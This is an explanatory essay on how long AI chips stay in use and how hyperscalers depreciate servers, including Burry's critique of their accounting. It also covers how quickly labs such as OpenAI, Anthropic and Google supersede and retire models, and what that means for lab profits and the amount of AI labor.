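A chip will therefore have a short working life, perhaps four to six years, only if new chips are easy to buy and much cheaper per unit of computing. A short life is even more likely if data centers have no spare power and customers can use the newer number formats. A longer life requires work that older chips can do well, and either a shortage of new chips or enough spare power to leave the old ones in place. New chips were scarce through most of 2026, so that year's prices are weak evidence of how long H100s would last in a well-supplied market.

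That may be changing. On November 30, 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic handed back chips, and that restrictions on Chinese customers might free up more. At first, rents for older chips didn't fall. In the week to November 28, the B300's rent fell by 5.7% while the H100's rose by 2.1%. If only the newest chips get cheaper to rent, owners will keep H100s running for longer, because replacing them will earn less. If H100 rents fall too, owners with spare power will still have little reason to switch them off until rents approach 32 cents an hour.

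## The dispute over useful lives in company accounts

Accounting rules require a company to estimate a server's useful life when it puts the server into use, before it knows how long the chips will stay worth running. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of choosing useful lives that were far too long.

These companies generally use straight-line depreciation, which means they record the same expense every year. A $42,000 GPU costs $7,000 a year over six years, $8,400 over five or $14,000 over three. The chip's book value is the part of its cost that the company hasn't yet recorded as an expense. With a six-year life, the book value after two years is $28,000.

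The company pays the full $42,000 at the start, whichever useful life it chooses. A longer life moves some of the expense from early years to later ones, so profits look higher at first and lower afterwards. Total profit over the chip's whole life stays the same.

### Server lives since 2020

Useful lives of three or four years used to be common for servers, and five or six years is now normal, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an article on the investor website The Footnotes Analyst. The table lists the changes that six companies have announced in their filings since 2020. The latest lives, except for Oracle's, come from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), which summarizes the companies' most recent annual reports.

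| Company | Changes to server lives since 2020 | Latest life |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for some servers (2025) | 6 years, or 5 for some servers |
| Microsoft | 3 to 4 years (fiscal 2021), 4 to 6 (fiscal 2023) | 2 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 years (2021), 4 to 6 (2023) | Generally 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years, in steps (2022–2023), 5 to 5.5 for most servers (2025) | 5 to 5.5 years |
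| Oracle | 4 to 5 years (fiscal 2023), 5 to 6 (fiscal 2025) | 6 years, as of fiscal 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years (2023) | 6 years |

Sean found no separate line for GPUs in the annual reports of any company except Oracle, which the article doesn't cover. The companies group them with ordinary servers and networking equipment. Usvyatsky (2025) points out in *Depreciation of GPUs* that when companies such as Amazon and Alphabet lengthened the useful lives they assigned to servers, many of their data centers ran mostly on CPUs. The companies then applied the same lives to a growing number of GPUs. A six-year server life is therefore weak evidence that anyone studied GPUs and found they last six years.

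Smaller companies have also been lengthening their estimates. The financial research company Hudson Labs lists seven companies that recently changed the estimated lives of their servers or similar equipment. Six lengthened them, and Amazon shortened them.

### Amazon's cut and Meta's extension

In February 2025 Amazon announced that it was cutting the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, starting that January. It cited faster technological change, especially in AI and machine learning.

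Amazon expected the change to lower its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, according to *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025), but that forecast covered only equipment it already owned. Including equipment bought during the year, the change added $1.4 billion to depreciation and cut net income by $1.0 billion. The quarterly cost more than doubled within the year because Amazon kept buying equipment. Figures that Hudson Labs extracted from Amazon's filings imply a cost of $217 million in the first quarter, $280 million in the second, $392 million in the third and roughly $500 million in the fourth.

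Amazon also retired some equipment early. It recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024, and expected the retirements to reduce its 2025 operating income by about another $600 million. These charges are better evidence of lost capacity than the switch from six years to five, because Amazon was taking working machines out of use. But they don't show how much computing power was lost, since a dollar of book value could represent a lot of old computing power or a little new computing power.

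Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years on the same day that Amazon shortened asset lives. The change lowered Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. Some commentators took the contrast as proof that managers can choose whatever useful life suits their profits.

The two companies' estimates are closer than that suggests. The shortened life Amazon uses for some of its servers is only six months below Meta's lengthened one, and Amazon's other servers still have a longer life than Meta's. The companies also use their servers differently. Amazon rents computing power to customers who can ask for the newest chips, while Meta runs its own services and can decide for itself when an old chip is good enough to rank advertisements.

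### Burry's $176 billion

Burry became famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. On November 10, 2025, he wrote on X that companies were inflating their earnings by extending the useful lives of their assets, and called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He argued that Nvidia's hardware has a product cycle of two to three years, so companies should not spread its cost over five or six.

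He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He expected this to overstate 2028 profits by about 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta.

Burry had bet against AI stocks. At the end of September 2025 his firm reported put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on $187 million of Nvidia shares and $912 million of shares in the software company Palantir. Those amounts are the value of the shares, and he probably paid far less for the options. It is unclear whether he still held them in November. His bets gave him a reason to exaggerate, though his arithmetic could still be right.

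A simple model, which is not Burry's own, shows how a figure like $176 billion can arise. Suppose the companies together spend $176 billion on chips at the start of each year from 2026 to 2028 and depreciate them over six years. They record depreciation of $29 billion in 2026, $59 billion in 2027 and $88 billion in 2028, a total of $176 billion. If the chips last only three years, depreciation should be twice as high, so the companies have understated it by $176 billion.

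The result depends heavily on the true life:

| True life of the chips | Depreciation understated, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $264 billion |
| 3 years | $176 billion |
| 4 years | $88 billion |
| 5 years | $35 billion |
| 6 years | None |

The choice of period matters too. If a chip lasts three years and the company assumes six, it records too little expense for the first three years and too much for the next three. For chips bought at the start of 2026, the excess expense begins in 2029, just after Burry's period ends.

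The excess depreciation would begin sooner for older chips. If the companies had bought $176 billion of chips every year since 2021, the excess on old chips would cancel the shortfall on new ones, and the three-year total would be zero. A large understatement of depreciation therefore requires both an unrealistically long useful life and growing purchases.

Purchases have been growing. Microsoft expects capital spending of about $175 billion in 2026, according to CFO Dive. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to June went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. If that share held all year, Microsoft alone would spend about $117 billion on these assets.

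If equipment lasts three years but is depreciated over six, three years of such spending would produce a $117 billion understatement of depreciation, before subtracting any excess depreciation on older equipment. That is two-thirds of Burry's total for the whole industry. His total therefore looks low for the useful lives he assumed, and those assumed lives are the weak part of his argument.

A product cycle is the time between one chip design and the next, but owners can keep using a chip long after its successor appears, as the continued demand for A100s and H100s shows. Even if new chips become plentiful, a useful life of four years seems more likely than two, and a four-year life halves the model's understatement.

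### The replies

Nvidia responded with a memo to Wall Street analysts. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), Nvidia argued that its customers use lives of four to six years because they have seen its chips last and stay in use that long. Usvyatsky reports that the memo also denied any resemblance to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Burry himself compared Nvidia to Cisco, the networking company at the center of the dot-com boom, whose customers had overspent on equipment.

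Nvidia's defense is partly circular because it relies on the useful lives in its customers' accounts, which Burry disputes. The chips' record of use is better evidence, although even the A100's record covered only five years at the time.

Usvyatsky rejects the word "fraud." Under U.S. rules, a useful life is an estimate that managers must support with evidence and auditors must accept. An estimate that later proves wrong counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or if the company did not follow the rules.

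She still thinks the companies deserve criticism for failing to revisit the useful lives of their servers once GPUs made up more of their fleets. In December 2025 she expected companies using six-year lives to follow Amazon and shorten them. Her criticism is stronger than Burry's because it doesn't depend on bad intentions or on chips lasting only two or three years.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave a different defense at the DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, arguing that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Better software can let the same chip serve more users, but many improvements help new chips as well. If an improvement doubles the output of both an H100 and a B200, the H100 still does the same fraction of the B200's work, so the owner of a full data center has as much reason as before to replace it. At a site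 with spare power, the H100 stays in place and its extra output adds to AI labor.

Cooper doesn't think the useful lives are unreasonable. Companies plan to replace equipment at different ages, so two companies can honestly choose different useful lives for the same chip. Managers who choose an unrealistic life also eventually have to explain either higher depreciation or a loss on equipment they retire early.

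Companies that assume different useful lives for the same chip can record the same annual expense. A company that plans to sell its chips subtracts the expected sale price before spreading the cost. If it pays $42,000 for a chip and expects to sell it for $21,000 after three years, it records $7,000 a year. A company that pays the same price and plans to throw the chip away after six years also records $7,000 a year.

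Cooper mainly objects to the accounting method. International rules require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, so an airline might use one life for an aircraft's frame and another for its engines. U.S. rules don't require this, so Cooper thinks depreciation on AI infrastructure may be too low in the early years.

Suppose a company pays $1 million for an installation, half for accelerators that last four years and half for power and cooling equipment that lasts twelve. If it depreciates the two halves separately, the expense is about $167,000 a year for the first four years. Depreciating everything as one asset over the average life of eight years lowers that to $125,000 a year, a quarter less, even though the company hasn't exaggerated how long any of the equipment lasts.

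He also objects to the way companies handle changed estimates. Suppose a company gives a $42,000 chip a six-year life and then, after two years, cuts the life to four. It records $7,000 of depreciation in each of the first two years and $14,000 in each of the last two. If it had used four years from the start, it would have recorded $10,500 every year. The company doesn't correct its earlier profits, so its recorded expense for the chip doubles in the third year.

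### Growing fleets and front-loaded depreciation

Straight-line depreciation is customary but not required. According to National Law Review, U.S. rules allow any systematic and rational method, including ones that charge more in the early years, if they better match how the owner uses up the asset's benefits.

One front-loaded method is called "sum of the years' digits." For a six-year life, the digits from one to six add up to 21, so the company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on. For a $42,000 chip that it expects to scrap after six years, this gives:

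| Year | Straight-line expense | Front-loaded expense | Straight-line book value at year end | Front-loaded book value at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | $12,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $21,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $7,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| 6 | $7,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

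Now suppose the chip earns $20,000 after running costs in its first year and $2,000 less each year after that, as newer chips push down its rent. It earns $90,000 in total, for a lifetime profit of $48,000 under either method. Front-loading the depreciation spreads that profit evenly, at $8,000 a year. Under the straight-line method, profit falls from $13,000 in the first year to $3,000 in the last.

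The choice makes no difference for a company that has bought 1,000 of these chips every year for at least six years. It owns 6,000 chips of all ages, and both methods give $42 million of depreciation and $48 million of profit.

The choice of depreciation method makes a large difference to the profit of a company that starts with 1,000 chips and doubles its purchases every year. In the sixth year the company buys 32,000 chips and owns 63,000, about half of them new, which together earn $1,146 million. Straight-line depreciation is $441 million and front-loaded depreciation is $642 million, so profit is $705 million under the first method and $504 million under the second. Straight-line profit is 40% higher only because most of the chips are in the years when they earn the most.

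The advantage disappears when growth stops. If the company keeps buying 32,000 chips a year, its straight-line depreciation triples to $1,344 million over the next five years. Profit per chip falls from about $11,200 to $8,000, even though each chip earns what the company expected when it bought it.

Depreciation can also lag behind spending because companies don't start charging it until equipment goes into service. In late 2025 hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of assets under construction, according to National Law Review. Those assets weren't producing AI labor yet either.

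Whether front-loading suits AI chips depends on how their earnings change with age. National Law Review cites reports that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule leaves half the cost after three years, while the front-loaded one leaves 29%. So second-hand prices may have fallen faster than straight-line depreciation, but "less than half" is too vague to show by how much. H100 rents fell through 2025 and then rose in 2026, a pattern that matches neither schedule. Front-loading seems the safer choice when newer chips are easy to buy, because rents are then most likely to fall as chips age.

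### Five ways to measure one chip

Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, wanted to know how much an outsider could learn about a company's chips. He reconstructed Meta's chip fleet from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent out computing power, which makes its figures easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have.

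He concludes that even if a company's old chips still work, its accounting may be wrong or its investment may earn too little. He asks separately whether the company spreads its costs over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A company might depreciate its chips sensibly and still lose money on them. It might also have to spend heavily on new chips while all its old ones still work.

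Rajgopal distinguishes four ways to value a chip and one way to measure the spending it requires. This example applies them to a chip that a company bought two years ago for $42,000. The chip still works at full speed, but a new one at the same price does twice as much work. The company expects the old chip to earn $8,000 a year for four more years, and a buyer would pay $18,000 for it today.

| Measure | What it means | In the example |
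|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | What the company paid, minus the depreciation so far | $28,000 |
| Value in use | What the chip's future earnings are worth to its owner now, discounted here at 15% a year | About $23,000 |
| Exit value | What a buyer would pay for the chip today | $18,000 |
| Replacement value | What it would cost to buy the same computing power today | $21,000 |
| Maintenance spending | What the company must spend each year to keep the business where it is | Depends on its rivals |

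Historical cost is the easiest to check, because auditors can compare it with what the company paid, but it quickly goes out of date when computing gets cheaper. Value in use is the right basis for deciding whether to keep a chip, although outsiders can't see it and managers tend to be optimistic about it. Exit value doesn't depend on the owner's estimates, but few used chips change hands and their prices rise and fall with shortages and gluts. Replacement value measures obsolescence most directly, but using it requires deciding what counts as "the same" computing power when chips differ in speed, memory and energy use.

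The idea of maintenance spending comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who defined it in 1986 as what a company must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. Suppose a company owns 1,000 of the chips in the example and 3% fail in a year. It can replace the lost computing power with 15 new chips for $630,000. If its rivals double their computing power and the company has to match them, it needs 500 new chips for $21 million. Depreciation is $7 million in both cases, so it could be far above or far below what the company needs to spend.

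Only the $630,000 replaces lost capacity, while the $21 million buys additional AI labor, even if the company feels it is making no progress.

### Write-downs and changes up to December 2026

Write-downs, which companies record when they accept that an asset has lost value, are like useful lives an imperfect sign of obsolescence, because the U.S. test is lenient. Rajgopal explains that a company must write equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, without any discount for delay, is less than its book value.

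The chip in the table has a book value of $28,000 and should earn $32,000 over the next four years, so it passes the test and its owner would not have to write it down, even though a buyer would pay only $18,000. Under international rules, which discount future cash, the owner would write off about $5,000. Companies also usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable new chips can offset unprofitable old ones. The absence of write-downs at American companies is therefore weak evidence that their chips have kept their value.

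Usvyatsky's prediction had not come true at Microsoft or Alphabet by their latest annual reports. Sean, writing in October 2026, found no recent change to server lives in either one. The most recent changes he lists for Amazon and Meta date from January 2025. Alphabet's report covers 2025 and Microsoft's runs to June 2026, so new estimates could still appear in the reports due in early 2027. The content-delivery company Fastly extended its useful-life estimate from five years to six, which reduced its net loss by $3.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs.

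PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that in July 2026 Microsoft did lengthen the estimated life of its data centers and offices, from 15 years to 25. Microsoft expected little benefit to its operating income. The change had a larger effect on its reported investment, because U.S. rules generally treat a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one.

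More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore fall outside its capital spending. Its capital spending forecast for 2026 dropped from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although CFO Dive describes its plans as largely unchanged. Anyone who uses reported capital spending to estimate how much AI labor a company is adding could mistake the drop for a $15 billion cut in those plans.

### What an accounting life implies about capacity

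A server's useful life in company accounts indicates when the company plans to stop using it. Amazon based its 2025 cut in useful life on a study of its own equipment, and few outsiders have data that good. But depreciation is a poor estimate of how much capacity a fleet loses each year. With a six-year life, the book value of 1,000 GPUs falls by half in three years. If 1% to 5% of the chips fail each year, about 860 to 970 of them still work after those three years.

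A chip may also keep working after its accounting life ends. If the company sells it, the chip's capacity leaves that company's fleet but stays in the world's compute stock. The published lives cover CPUs and networking equipment as well, so the planned life of the accelerators could be shorter or longer than the published figure.

For a projection of AI labor, it makes the most sense to treat an accounting life as a possible retirement age for chips. One can assume that 1% to 5% of chips fail each year and that owners switch off the rest after five or six years, then check how much the result changes if they wait until year eight. Burry's two to three years would make sense as a retirement age only if owners switched their chips off that early.

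## How quickly deployed models are superseded

Hyperscalers plan to keep a server for five or six years, but the models running on it change much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually release a model's successor within a few months, and they now shut most models down one to two years after launch.

### From release to shutdown

Business customers mostly use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The shutdown dates in the table come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and most release dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when products lose support. A successor here means the next model in the same line, not counting updates that kept the old name.

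| Model | Released | Months until successor | Months until shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 43 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11 (GPT-4.1) | 32 (scheduled) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4 (GPT-5) | 20 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 (GPT-5.1) | 16 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 (GPT-5.2) | 17 (scheduled) |
| Claude 2.0 | July 2023 | 4 (Claude 2.1) | 24 |
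| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 15 (Opus 4) | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 3 (Sonnet 4) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 4 (Opus 4.5) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 (Opus 4.6) | 14 (scheduled) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | February 2024 | 3 (1.5 Pro) | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 8 (2.0 Flash) | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 4 (2.5 Flash) | 16 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are retiring newer models sooner after release. OpenAI kept GPT-4 available for more than three and a half years but plans to shut down GPT-5 after 16 months. Anthropic ran Claude 2.0 for two years, while the six 2025 models for which it has set shutdown dates will each have run for 12 to 14 months.

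These figures somewhat exaggerate the trend, because the only recent models with shutdown dates are short-lived ones. GPT-5.2, for example, is almost a year old, and OpenAI has not announced a shutdown date for it. Google's dates can also be uncertain. According to the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one Google page listed October 20, 2026 for that model while another listed no date.

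Successors are also arriving faster. OpenAI's main line went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026 in eight steps, or about one every two months. Anthropic has replaced its latest Opus model about every ten weeks since May 2025, according to the release dates on endoflife.date. At that pace, Anthropic would release about 26 versions of Opus over the life of a server that lasts five years.

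Many of these releases are modest updates, so labs don't pay the full cost of a new model for each one. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) treats GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as one generation and dates the next from GPT-5.2, which has newer training data and apparently a new architecture.

A shutdown ends access to a model but doesn't destroy it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, and Amazon's and Google's cloud services can keep some Claude models running after Anthropic stops. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

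### How fast customers move

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

Fast growth accounts for part of that share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and two such quarters would multiply it by 2.1. If existing customers had kept spending the same amount on old models and only the additional revenue had gone to new ones, the old models would still bring in 48% of the total. They bring in less than 20%, so at least 58% of the earlier spending must have moved to newer models or stopped within six months.

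Anthropic grew faster than that earlier in the year. If its revenue had tripled in six months, the minimum would be 40%. At these rates, a model loses at least 64% to 82% of its revenue in a year, while 1% to 5% of chips fail.

Some customers switch automatically. Google lets developers call a model by an alias that always points to the latest stable version.

Others keep using old models for as long as they can. When Google closed Gemini 2.5 Pro to new users, developers wrote in the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that they still relied on it. One complained that the newer models didn't include web search on the free tier. OpenAI still offers text-embedding-ada-002, a model from December 2022 that turns text into lists of numbers for search. A customer who switched to a newer model would have to reprocess every stored document.

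Old models can also be profitable. The research company FutureSearch found that OpenAI's average profit margin rose because its sales shifted toward cheaper, older models and enterprise deals, not because its newest models became more profitable to run.

For some jobs, an old model still works as well as a new one. In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) used Llama 4, a downloadable model from Meta, to describe mining sites in satellite images. They report that, with the images simplified first, Llama 4 distinguished mines from cities as well as much more powerful models did.

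### Earning back the cost of development

A model pays for itself if it earns more revenue before customers leave than it cost to develop and run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models can do this even while their developer loses money.

*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, when it also spends $1 billion training a successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the next model. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

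The example leaves out the cost of running the models. A model whose revenue is twice its training cost breaks even only if running it costs no more than half of that revenue.

Sevilla and colleagues checked the argument against GPT-5. They counted everything OpenAI sold between August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, and December 11, when it released GPT-5.2:

| OpenAI, GPT-5 generation | Estimate |
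|---|---|
| Revenue over four months | $6 billion |
| Computing cost of serving users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Gross profit from this generation therefore covered about 40% of its development cost. At $500 million a month, covering the full cost would have taken ten months instead of the four months the generation had. But almost all of that gross profit went to staff, marketing and administration.

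Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that four months of research spending is an arbitrary choice. Earlier work on reasoning models also contributed to GPT-5, and some of the $5 billion will have helped later models. The $2 billion includes profit from older models such as GPT-4o but leaves out what GPT-5 earned after December.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 also show a large gap between gross profit and research spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the accounts to reporting by Ed Zitron that the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.1 billion, and Prof G Media's *How unprofitable is AI really* lists $7.5 billion in cost of revenue and $19.2 billion in research and development, so gross profit covered only 29% of research spending. That comparison is harsh, since much of the research was for models that would bring in revenue only later.

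Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). But in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz reports, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

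Operating margin is normally calculated after subtracting the cost of research on a company's next models. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so its next models probably cost far more than the current ones did. If revenue from the current models can cover that larger cost, it has very likely covered the cost of the current models too. Companies choose what to leave out of an "adjusted" margin, often including pay in shares, so the real margin may be lower.

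The S-1 also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, the headline figure in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's share price rose, so it has no bearing on whether the models are profitable.

Anthropic needs each new model to succeed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's computing commitments come to roughly $800 billion, almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and that its customers can leave at any time. A lab's lead also doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best freely downloadable model was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity skills.

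### How a rival's progress lowers a model's value

Zhang and Zhang's theory of AI models as capital tries to explain why models lose value so quickly. Each lab has a stock of model capability, K, that changes over time:

dK/dt = F(C, D) − δK

F is the new capability that the lab gets from computing power C and data D, and δ is the depreciation rate. This is the same kind of law as the one for AI workers, except that the depreciation rate depends on what other labs do:

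δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap

δ₀ covers wear on servers and upkeep of the code, and g is how fast the technological frontier advances. The gap is the natural logarithm of the best rival's capability divided by the lab's own, and counts as zero for the leader. The sensitivity to frontier growth is

δ₁ = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of labs and θ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in capability.

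Suppose there are four labs, θ is 1 and the frontier advances by 40% a year. Then δ₁ is 1.75, so a leader that stops improving loses value at a rate of 70% a year and has half its value left after a year. With the calibrated gap sensitivity, δ₂ = 0.6, a lab whose best rival is 20% more capable has an annual rate of loss 11 percentage points higher.

Zhang and Zhang's argument depends mostly on assumptions about customers. They assume that a lab's market share depends on its capability and price relative to its rivals', according to a standard formula called a logit. They also assume that the frontier advances at a constant rate whatever the labs do. Under these assumptions, a lab loses customers when a rival improves. They argue that the rival's improvement also makes extra capability less valuable to the lab, but this argument works only for labs with less than half the market, so it doesn't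 cover a dominant leader.

Zhang and Zhang describe δ₁ as derived but don't show the steps when they introduce it. Part of it is easy to reproduce. If equal rivals advance and one lab stands still, that lab's market share falls at a rate of θ(1 − 1/N) times g. The 1 added to this term is harder to justify. Differentiating their own expression for the value of extra capability, with prices and total demand held fixed, gives θ(1 − 2/N). In the example, this lowers δ₁ from 1.75 to 0.5 and the leader's annual loss from 70% to 20%. The theory gives a good reason why frontier growth should make models lose value, but its formula doesn't reliably predict how fast.

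A bigger problem with using the model to project AI labor is that its first equation subtracts all depreciation from capability, including the part due to rivals. A superseded model's weights don't change, as the paper points out, so a competitor's release doesn't make the model worse at its job. A projection of how much work AI can do should therefore count only δ₀ as depreciation.

Recent events fit the idea that a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because customers disliked some of its new models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% that quarter. In a market growing this fast, a lab can earn more even as it falls behind its rivals.

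### Why the chips keep working

When a lab retires a model, it can use the chips to run the successor. Anthropic says it retires old models "to ensure capacity for new model releases." According to the forum post *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI's 2026 shutdowns were instead meant to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

Suppose a company runs 15,000 AI workers on 1,000 chips, about the ratio in Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI. If a new model did the same tasks with half the computation, the company could load the new weights onto the same chips and run 30,000 workers. The old weights might be worth nothing, but the stock of AI labor would double, because better software can raise the output of every installed chip that can run it.

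The labs' recommended replacements suggest that gains like this are common. OpenAI directs users of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, to GPT-6 Luna. It also recommends Luna to users of GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. Google directed users of Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Flash, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line. Neither company says how much computation the replacements need, but both evidently think a small new model can replace a large old one.

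Falling prices also suggest large gains from new models. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, or halving about every three months. Better chips and stronger competition presumably account for part of the fall, so new models alone lower prices by less than 13-fold a year.

### When a new model reduces AI labor

A new model can reduce the amount of AI labor if it needs more computation per task. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. If a company shut down a small model and moved its users to one that needed three times the computation, the same chips would do a third as much of the old work. AI labor would still grow if the new model could do enough jobs that the old one couldn't. Labs usually offer small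 models alongside large ones, so customers can avoid paying for capability they don't need.

Some new models are too large to run well on old chips. A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that current frontier models have 5 to 10 trillion weights. At half a byte each, 7 trillion weights take up 3.5 terabytes. That is a quarter of the memory in a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, but it would fill more than five servers of eight H100s each, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Even for a much smaller model that fits on both, the commenter estimates that reading a million tokens costs 6 cents on H100s and 2 cents on Blackwell chips.

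H100s that can't run a new model can still run older or smaller ones, so the new model doesn't reduce the work they can do. AI labor falls only if customers no longer want any of the models that H100s can run. The chips would then sit idle and stop being worth running sooner.

Training is a more persistent drain on compute because labs have to repeat it for every generation of models. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 40% of its compute to serve users in 2025. If the rest went to research and training, OpenAI could have run two and a half times as much AI labor by not developing new models. Future models would therefore have to do at least two and a half times as much work per chip as existing ones to make up for the chips used to develop them. If most of the 13-fold yearly fall in prices comes from better models, labs achieve that improvement within a year.

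A lab can later switch its training chips to serving users, so they aren't lost. Like the spare chips that protect a large job from failures, they raise the cost of each running AI worker without raising the depreciation rate.

Fast growth makes the drain larger. The LessWrong commenter considers a lab that spends half its revenue on serving users. If its needs are steady, it can serve users with half its chips and use the profit to pay for the other half, which do research. But if it will need three times as many chips next year, and wants to use as many for research this year as it will use to serve users then, research alone would take one and a half times the chips it has now.

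### The owner's loss and everyone else's gain

A lab that loses its customers to a better model loses money, but much of that money goes to someone else. Suppose customers pay Lab A $10 billion a year for work that costs $6 billion to run. Lab B spends $5 billion developing a model that does the same work but costs $3 billion a year to run. It charges $8 billion a year, and every customer switches.

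| Who | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Lab A | −$4 billion |
| Lab B | +$5 billion |
| Customers | +$2 billion |
| Total | +$3 billion |

The total gain equals the saving in running costs. Half the computing power that did this work is now free for other work, so the stock of AI labor rises even though Lab A's model has become worthless.

New models can still arrive too often. In this example, Lab B earns back its $5 billion in a year, but society takes 20 months to recover that cost, because $4 billion of Lab B's yearly profit used to go to Lab A. If a third lab replaces Lab B's model after 16 months, Lab B has made a net profit of $1.7 billion, but society has gained only $4 billion from a model that cost $5 billion to develop.

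The example leaves out two benefits that could easily reverse that result: later labs learn from Lab B's model, and cheaper AI attracts new uses. Zhang and Zhang argue that when prices fall, developers build agents that reason for longer and use more tools, so total spending on AI can rise. Spending has risen. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue went from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Because prices have been falling so quickly, use must have grown much faster than revenue, so there has been plenty of other work for the chips that better models free up.

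Retiring a model also has downsides that don't show up in anyone's profits. Anthropic notes that customers have to move to a new version and researchers can no longer compare new models with the old one. Some users also value a particular model's character. Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 as a trial before retiring it, and later published a support page for people going through such a change.

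The LessWrong post argues that the pressure to keep training new models threatens individual labs but can't threaten the industry. If nobody could afford to train a successor, nothing would supersede the current models, and companies would keep selling them at a profit. The post is right that existing models could keep working, provided customers pay more than it costs to run them. A lab with $800 billion in commitments might still go bankrupt if its revenue stopped growing. Its chips would then pass to other companies or stay with the cloud providers that own them, and either could keep running existing models.

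## Why better chips destroy value and add AI labor

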